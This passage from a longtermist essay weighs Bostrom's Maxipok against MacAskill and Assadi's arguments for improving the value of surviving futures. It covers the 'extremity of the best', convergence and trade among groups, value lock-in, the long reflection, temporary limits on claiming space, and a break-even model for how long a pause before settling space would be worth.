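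Another argument for aiming only to avoid existential catastrophe is that value may have a low ceiling, so that almost any decent future comes close to it. This works only under narrow conditions, as the earlier comparison of bounded views showed. One condition is that badness has a limit too. If it doesn't, terrible futures could vary enormously in value, and making one of them less terrible could matter more than anything else. A reader of the paper thought vast numbers of miserable lives unlikely, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives, but made an exception for suffering that someone inflicts deliberately as a threat. That reasoning also fails for beings who aren't free to die.

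### How much better the best uses might be

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than anything else that every other use is worth almost nothing by comparison. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea the "extremity of the best", and call whatever yields the most value per unit of resources "valorium". A civilization that produced valorium would have an enormously good future, and any future without it would be close to worthless by comparison.

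They state the claim precisely in terms of efficiency, meaning the value that a use of resources produces per unit. Start with all the uses that future people might make of resources, weighted by how likely they are on present evidence and assuming no extinction soon. Then compare the average efficiency of two groups:

| Group | Uses it includes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | Those with positive value, leaving out any that reach 90% of the efficiency of the 99.9th percentile |
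| Best uses | Those that reach at least 90% of the efficiency of the most efficient use |

The claim called "the extremity of the best" is true if ordinary uses of cosmic resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best uses.

This is a demanding standard. If just one in a hundred ordinary uses were a fifth as good as the best, that alone would raise the average for ordinary uses to about a five-hundredth of the best, and the claim would be false.

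The claim depends on how good the likely uses of matter are. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't establish the claim, because people don't arrange matter at random, as the earlier comparison with aircraft showed. A heavy-tailed distribution of value, meaning one where extreme cases are fairly common, doesn't establish it either, because physics limits how much value a given amount of matter can yield. The size of the gap depends on where that limit lies and how thick the tail is.

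MacAskill and Assadi look for evidence in human experience, at first assuming that only the quality of experience matters. Some people describe extraordinary peaks. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and counting "a few seconds" as five, this would make the bliss about 60 million times as valuable per second as ordinary life.

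Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, collected more ordinary reports. In 2019 they paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall their most intense pleasures and pains. After they removed likely bots, 97 adults remained. The median respondent rated the most intense experience as twice as intense as the second most intense, for both pleasure and pain. A few gave far higher ratios, up to 99 for pleasure.

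Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that human pleasures and pains probably vary in intensity by a factor of at least 100. If each step down from the top halved the intensity, six or seven steps would cover a factor of 100. They also simulated people recalling experiences from two kinds of distribution, and the answers fitted the heavy-tailed distribution better.

The survey gives the extremity of the best only modest support. Respondents gave a ratio only for the top step, so the rest of the range is extrapolated. Their answers were also inconsistent: when they rated the same experiences on a scale from 0 to 10, nearly nine in ten gave scores closer together than the ratios they had described. Either the scale compresses differences between intense experiences or people use phrases like "twice as intense" loosely. Even a hundredfold range from the mildest pleasure to the strongest is only a tenth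 of the gap that the extremity of the best requires. But respondents could compare only experiences they had lived through, and far better ones may be possible.

Research on perception suggests the opposite. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to what they start with. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 would need an extra 20 grams to notice a change in a kilogram. The Weber–Fechner law holds that perceived intensity rises with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of perceived intensity. Multiplying the stimulus by a thousand would then add only about ten times as much as doubling it once.

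Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, found that pleasant and unpleasant feelings each followed Weber's law when participants were asked directly about that kind of feeling. The participants were all undergraduates without depression. The result also doesn't show that feelings have a narrow range, because deriving a logarithmic relationship from Weber's law requires the further assumption that every just-noticeable step feels equally large.

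Both kinds of evidence could be right. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that pleasure might level off within one kind of experience but differ vastly between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether people would choose ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, or three days of the best experience possible followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. They think the first option is intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. Neither option involves any risk, so caution can't explain the preference, though a lack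 of imagination might.

Evolution gives a reason to distrust such intuitions. An animal that meets a predator can lose all its future chances to reproduce within minutes, but nothing can benefit it as much in so short a time. This could explain why terrible pain is so much easier to produce in people than great joy. Beings with a different evolutionary history might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

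The question is even harder if value doesn't consist only of experience, because nobody knows how to judge whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the extremity of the best, which seems right because the evidence comes from beings very different from the ones in question.

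### Division among groups

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, the future needn't be all or nothing, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that produce valorium hold 30% of the galaxies and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3, and other shares could give any value from 0 to 1. The future could also have an intermediate value if most civilizations drift toward the best path but a few never do, or if individuals divide their own resources between good and poor uses.

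A small shift in these shares would change the value of the future without averting any catastrophe. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the valorium producers expect to hold a 30% share. Raising their share by one percentage point adds 0.008 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.003.

A reader of the paper replied that division could support Dichotomy if the number of groups were very large. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 30% chance of using their resources well, the share used well would almost always be between 29% and 31%. Surviving futures would then all have nearly the same value, and the main aim would be to avoid extinction until the division took place. With four groups, there is a 24% chance that none uses its resources well, a 41% chance that one does and a 26% chance that two do, so the value of surviving futures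 would vary widely.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the groups choosing independently. If they all learn from the same ideas, consult the same AI advisers or inherit the same laws, they may succeed or fail together. Also, a narrow cluster of outcomes supports Maxipok only if nothing can move it. If better public debate raised each group's chance from 30% to 31%, the whole cluster would move up by a thirtieth of its value. The reader thought the average would be hard to influence, which may be true, but it doesn't follow from there being many groups.

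*Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier post on LessWrong, gives a different reason to expect clusters. It argues that a civilization has to get many decisions right to come anywhere near the best future, and almost certainly won't do so by luck. Great futures therefore come from some process that systematically makes good decisions, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. Different groups could instead divide a world between them, but according to the post such mixed results are fairly unlikely because trade would tend to remove them.

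### Uncertainty about the distribution

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one on which the future will be worth either 0 or 1, and another on which any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They would then put a 40% chance on a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9, which is far too high for a dichotomy.

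Maxipok can hold even when the value of surviving is uncertain. Someone might think that surviving futures are either all worth 0.2 or all worth 0.9, be unsure which, and be certain that nothing we do could change the answer. Extinction is worth 0, so the possible values form three clusters and Dichotomy is false. But every action's trajectory impact is zero, so this person should still follow Maxipok.

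Maxipok is undermined by a reasonable chance that our choices can change how good the future is if we survive. That chance needn't be high. In the world-government case, a 20% chance that the 5% loss would happen and last is enough to cancel the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction.

A defender could respond that Dichotomy should dominate our decisions even if it is unlikely, because more is at stake if it is true. On some ways of comparing moral theories, this does follow from the extremity of the best. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning leads to the problem described earlier, in which ever more extreme theories dominate our decisions, without end.

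MacAskill and Assadi consider a similar argument from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If civilizations don't converge on the same values, perhaps there are no such facts, and perhaps less is then at stake in how anyone uses the galaxies. They reply that people could fail to converge even if moral facts exist, because they might not care about those facts. One reader also doubted that less would be at stake without moral facts, since people who reject moral realism can still consistently hold that they ought to help the poor, and that this would be true even if they didn't care about the poor.

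### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to asking whether Maxipok is false, because a rule of thumb isn't true or false. It gives good answers more or less often than the other rules people might adopt, so a few exceptions can't refute it. The reader thought MacAskill and Assadi had argued against a much stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. To replace Maxipok, the reader said, they would have to offer practical guidance for finding better actions and show that people who followed it would do more good.

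The point about exceptions is fair, but Bostrom also wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" in impersonal choices, and a rule given that much weight has to be reliable in the most important cases. MacAskill and Assadi do propose a replacement in *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper. They would have people work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include making treaties lapse unless governments renew them, stopping premature claims on resources in space, and preventing any single country or company from controlling advanced AI. They don't estimate how much any of these would achieve, so they haven't met the reader's demand for evidence.

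The same reader found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Lock-in, where values or institutions become effectively permanent, is the most likely way for anything done now to affect the distant future. Perhaps most lock-ins that would take us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

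If that is right, much of the dispute is about labels, because what Bostrom calls reducing existential risk would often be what *Better Futures* calls improving Flourishing. The two sides could support the same work, though they would still disagree about moderate losses like the 5% in the world-government case. The reader accepted some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't, but thought the weaker claim could still guide many decisions. Nobody has shown how common such exceptions would be.

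Someone can accept that futures cluster and still want a second aim. *Beyond Maxipok* recommends making "good reflective governance" more likely, meaning a society that reasons well enough, from a good enough starting point, to reach a great future. The long-run effects of extinction are predictable because nobody recovers from it. A society that reasons well might be similarly stable, since it would try to leave its successors at least as able to reason. But a thoughtful dictatorship with the wrong goals might also be stable. The post therefore advises against committing to any particular system yet, and favors general habits such as truth-seeking and cooperation. On Bostrom's broad definition, permanent rule by such a dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe, so this second aim partly overlaps with Maxipok.

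Another reader defended Maxipok on practical grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. People who give up Maxipok could end up favoring drastic action by whoever can impose a choice on everyone else.

This is a strong reason to keep survival as a shared public goal, but it is stronger against some alternatives than others. Rival governments could all support a temporary ban on claiming other star systems, each hoping to do better later, without agreeing on what anyone should eventually do with them. People who share a goal can also disagree about how to achieve it. A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that people who want to avoid an AI catastrophe still disagree about whether to slow AI development or press on in the hope of making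 it safe before someone less careful builds it.

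## Whether misuse would correct itself, and whether waiting would help

A civilization with billions of years ahead of it would have time to notice that it was wasting its galaxies. If it would then correct the mistake, people today should concentrate on survival and leave decisions about using the galaxies to wiser descendants. People today have a reason to work against misuse only if it would otherwise last and acting now would make a difference.

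### Whether later people would agree on what is best

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that self-correction would require most people with power to reach roughly the right view of what makes a future good and to want to act on it. These people would also have to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they had never cared about. Someone devoted to a particular cause may stick with it after learning that another would do more good, and a civilization of such well-meaning people could spread its founders' mistakes across space.

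There are some reasons for optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved over the past few centuries. Many moral disputes rest on factual ones, which superintelligent advisers could help settle. Wealth might also help, because once people have all they can use for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. Altruists also have more reason than most people to save for the distant future, so their share of the world's wealth might grow.

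Moorhouse and MacAskill think these arguments are far from convincing. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them reveals little about what people would do with a galaxy once everyone was healthy and rich. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now could end up far apart, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government.

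Past moral progress is hard to judge, because we measure it by the values it produced. Even if it was real, its causes may not apply to other cases. Groups that suffered discrimination won rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens, people who will never exist and digital minds designed not to complain can't do that.

The evidence on wealth is also discouraging. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Selfish wants don't always run out either, since someone might want a second thousand years of bliss as much as the first, or want to collect galaxies. People also may not follow advice. For example, someone might suspect that after long reflection they would see no reason to favor their partner over a stranger, but still buy their partner a birthday present.

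Their main argument is meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, reflection might reveal them, but the truth could seem so alien that people would ignore it or avoid learning it. If there are no moral facts, people who start with different moral views have little reason to converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

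This argument is strongest on the linear view, where small disagreements about the best use of a galaxy can mean losing most of the value. Rough agreement would be enough on a view where a modest utopia achieves nearly all the possible value.

The best future might come about without anyone aiming at it. Countries have grown rich although most of their citizens cared mainly about their own families. But people usually make more money by trading with others, who gain too, whereas creating extra happy people may do nothing for those already alive. Self-interest could even lead people to create digital servants with poor lives.

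In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at under 1% of what it could be. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to around 10%, and further study lowered it to 5–10%. An F of 0.1 therefore already includes the chance that later people will correct their mistakes, so raising it for that reason would count that chance twice.

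### What trade could achieve

A minority with the right values could also bargain for what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if mostly-great futures are hard to reach, this is the most likely route to one, even with a minority as small as one person in a million.

In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, with invented percentages, 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and don't care about other galaxies, while 1% are total utilitarians who value all galaxies equally. If each group controls its share of every galaxy, the majority gets 99% of what it wants and the minority gets 1%. If the minority instead trades its share of the Milky Way for all the other galaxies, the majority gets everything it wants and the minority misses out on at most one galaxy in 20 billion. The majority might demand better terms, but it loses nothing it cares about by trading.

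This works because one group is easy to satisfy. If both groups have linear views and disagree about how to use every galaxy, one group's gain is the other's loss unless they find a use that serves both. Suppose hedonists and people who prize wisdom each hold half the galaxies, so each group gets 50% of its maximum. If beings who were both blissful and wise achieved 80% of the maximum on each view, filling all the galaxies with them would raise both groups to 80%. If such beings achieved only 40%, both groups would do better using their galaxies separately.

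Having similar views doesn't guarantee that two groups can strike a good bargain. Two religions that each want to fill space with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

How well a linear view fares therefore depends heavily on how much its supporters own before trade begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of this group, and they would still have to agree among themselves.

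### Threats and concentrated power

People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources, which leaves him worse off whether or not he gives in.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin a good future. Suppose a civilization puts 99% of its resources to the best use and 1% into carrying out threats. If the harm per unit of resources is as bad as the best use is good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the harm is a hundred times as bad, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Threats can also do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied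 the problem in depth, and they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

Concentrated power is a simpler obstacle, since a minority with nothing to offer can't bargain. If one person in a thousand holds the right view, a group of ten rulers chosen at random has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Actual rulers are unlikely to be a random sample, and MacAskill expects people who seize power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than most. Majority rule can also block trade, if the majority bans something it doesn't value but a minority values greatly.

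Even someone who favors waiting before settling space has a reason to strike some bargains early. People who aren't yet rich might get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources and sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply. Once they are enormously rich, their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy, with each additional unit of resources worth nearly as much to them as the last.

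### How early choices could last

If later generations wouldn't correct misuse by themselves, it matters whether anything done now could still affect them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, looks for events that could easily have gone another way, with effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan and change its expected value in a predictable direction.

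History seems to be evidence against lasting outcomes, because empires fall and beliefs change. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into one, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in one slot. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that kept serving their aims. New technology could remove all of these limits.

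MacAskill's leading example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then let the AGI run the state, or build every military and police robot to obey the same constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all, and occasionally restart an original copy to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court disagreed about what the Constitution meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way.

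A society that designs its successors could preserve its values without enforcement. If a regime could choose the preferences of each new generation, its citizens would sincerely support it, and it would not need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could end it by designing new minds to share their own values.

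Early choices could also last because nobody is able to take a star system from its owners. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invading ship must carry its own fuel for braking, since it can't count on finding equipment at its destination. According to the rocket equation, a ship moving at half the speed of light, with exhaust at a tenth of light speed, needs about 240 kilograms of total mass at the start of braking for every kilogram that arrives. A peaceful probe has the same problem, but it may need to deliver only a few grams, while an invader has to deliver enough to defeat an entire industrial system.

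Lasers don't need to brake, but they can't change course. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes someone in the Andromeda galaxy firing at the Milky Way. The attacker sees the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then. Defenders might still have to give up the most efficient structures if those are too big to dodge. If defenders do have the advantage, good uses of resources are protected as well as bad ones, because a minority that uses its galaxies well can keep them.

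A government could make its power permanent in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. He expects events this century to settle roughly a third of the current uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover.

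### The case that effects wash out

Some longtermists think that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as an argument for Maxipok that doesn't depend on Dichotomy.

An effect has to persist extremely reliably to matter on a cosmic scale. Suppose a good founding constitution improves the future, but half the remaining improvement disappears every million years. That improvement would be far more durable than any institution in history, yet its average over a billion years would be only about 0.14% of its original size.

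One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* doubted that even an AGI with fixed values would keep a civilization on course. It would keep learning, and new evidence could completely change how it pursued the same goals. New experiences could also change what the concepts in its goals mean. For example, an AGI told to protect all persons might have to decide whether some new type of mind is a person, and a series of such decisions could take it far from what its founders meant. The reader added that rational agents sometimes choose at random, so an AGI might eventually undermine its own regime by chance. If the chance of that were one in a million each century, it would almost certainly happen within a billion years.

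Restarting the original copy is only a partial answer. The copy would have to learn about the new minds before ruling on them, and the reader thinks learning would change its values. Founders could forbid it to learn, but then the constitution would have no sensible way to deal with anything new.

However, even if values shift over time, early choices still matter unless every starting point leads to the same values. If two civilizations both reinterpret their constitutions, but only one started with concern for digital minds, they might end up further apart than they began. The objection is also weaker for the division of the galaxies, because owners can change their other values and still keep what they own.

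MacAskill argues that people who expect the effects of everything but extinction to fade over time can't easily make an exception for AI takeover. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilization of its own. To call this bad in the long run, they must think they can compare the value of two civilizations far into the future. He sees no strong reason why they could do that for AI and humanity but not for, say, a US-dominated world and a China-dominated one. They could reply that AI might differ from people far more than any two countries do from each other. That would make the comparison easier, but they would still be conceding that who controls the future can have lasting effects.

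The effects of most present choices will probably fade, but a few choices, especially those about AI institutions and the ownership of space, might have lasting effects. Those are also the choices a civilization could postpone.

### The long reflection

Because a civilization would lose so little by delaying, it could think for a long time before it settles the galaxies. Ord proposes three phases in *The Precipice*: reaching "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then a Long Reflection on what to aim for, and then fulfilling humanity's potential. People would need to be confident about the broad outline of ethics before taking bold steps they might be unable to reverse, but they wouldn't need to settle every question.

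MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating these issues for 10,000 years, and another time suggested a million years. Even a million-year wait would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range.

A shorter period of reflection might be enough. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that a few years of reflection with help from AI could achieve more than a thousand years without AI. He warns that without reflection, people might take practices such as factory farming into space. He also argues that reflection is worthwhile even if there are no moral facts, since careful thought can still improve a decision.

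### Objections to a long pause

The best-known attack on the long reflection is Robin Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). Hanson argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing them for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks that much control would amount to a world government. Ord had hoped to avoid one, and preferred to keep binding international rules to a minimum.

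Hanson also worries that the pause might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate could come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, turning the delay into misuse.

His argument is persuasive against stopping all irreversible change, but much less persuasive against postponing one kind. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and departures for other stars could be one of them. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, raises a different problem. Making civilization safe may require irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and space, which people were supposed to leave until later. People may therefore have to reflect while they are still making civilization safe.

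Others fear that a pause would make people worse at thinking. The essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering. Without such pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people who disagree with them suffer for it. If economic growth also stopped, people could get richer only at others' expense, and they would have a strong incentive to use moral arguments to attack one another. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests migration as a check, because people's moves are evidence about which societies are better. But he also suggests limits to keep any country from becoming too populous, and the essay notes that these could close the most attractive countries to newcomers.

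Much of this applies only if the pause also stops growth, and a ban on leaving the solar system wouldn't stop growth for a long time. The Sun gives off over a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. A civilization that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could increase its energy use by 3% a year for about 700 years before it needed another star. Growth at that rate could therefore continue throughout a pause of a few centuries, but not throughout one of 10,000 years.

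The essay concludes that people should reflect while they expand. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* agreed, arguing that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against experience. Reflection and expansion might be easier to combine than they seem. MacAskill describes a probe that could build an industrial base in another galaxy and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. Probes could therefore leave before people decide how to use the resources they reach. But someone would still have to decide who gives the instructions, and if star systems are easy to defend, that decision could be as permanent as any other.

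### Temporary limits on claiming space

Governments could postpone the division of space without a worldwide period of reflection. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests limits that would take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. He also suggests that new space laws and treaties include a clause making claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement, which he thinks might meet little resistance. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* likewise suggests that governments may find it easiest to agree on questions that aren't urgent, including settlement beyond the solar system.

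Limits within the solar system would be harder to negotiate but could matter sooner. A country that took a large share of the Sun's energy could outgrow all others without fighting anyone. Existing law offers limited protection. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) calls the main space treaty "deeply aspirational" and points out that it gives peaceful scientific exploration no priority over other uses of space.

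*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty written now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. MacAskill's answer is to make new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

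An expiry date also addresses Hanson's fear of a pause that never ends, but it creates a risk that the pause will end too early. If renewal requires the consent of every major power, one country that is ready to launch can end the ban by refusing. Requiring unanimous agreement to end the ban would instead let one country keep it in place forever. Requiring a large majority for renewal would reduce both risks.

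A ban on launches would also be hard to enforce, because small probes need so little energy. Once someone has the equipment, a single undetected launch might let them claim a large amount of cosmic resources.

### How long a pause would be worth

None of these writers calculates a break-even point, but the model of Surviving and Flourishing makes it possible. Suppose a pause would raise F from 0.10 to 0.11 and would add a risk *h* of existential catastrophe each year. After *t* years, the pause is still worthwhile if

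0.11 × e^(−*ht*) > 0.10,

which means that *ht* must be less than the natural logarithm of 1.1, or about 0.095. At an added risk of 0.1% a year, a pause of up to about 95 years is worthwhile. At 1% a year, the limit is under ten. The chance of surviving everything else, S, multiplies both sides and cancels out. Larger improvements in F justify longer pauses:

| Added risk per year | F rises from 0.10 to 0.11 | F rises from 0.10 to 0.20 | F rises from 0.10 to 0.50 |
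|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 953 years | 6,900 years | 16,000 years |
| 0.1% | 95 years | 690 years | 1,600 years |
| 1% | 9.5 years | 69 years | 160 years |

The delay itself hardly affects these figures. If each year of waiting also loses a billionth of the future's value, as in Bostrom's billion-year example, the 95-year limit becomes shorter by about 50 minutes. With no added risk at all, the same improvement in F would justify waiting about 90 million years. (People who care only about those now alive would use very different figures, since nearly all of them would die during a 95-year pause.)

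Waiting adds only the risk that an earlier start would have removed. If civilization faces a 0.1% risk each year while it waits, but would still face 0.06% a year in the early centuries of settlement, the pause adds only 0.04% a year and the limit rises to about 240 years. As in Binder's model of when to launch superintelligence, the result depends on how two levels of risk compare.

The limit also depends on whether the pause works. If the pause has only a one-in-four chance of raising F to 0.11 and otherwise changes nothing, the expected F is 0.1025, and the limit at 0.1% a year falls from 95 years to about 25. The same calculation applies to Hanson's worry that a pause might never end. If a permanent pause leaves a future worth about 0, even a pause that adds no other risk is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 9%.

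For the smallest improvement in the table, a 10,000-year reflection would be worthwhile only if the added risk were below about one in 100,000 a year, which supports Ord's decision to put existential security first. For the same improvement, a five-year reflection with the help of AI would be worthwhile even with an added risk of nearly 2% a year.
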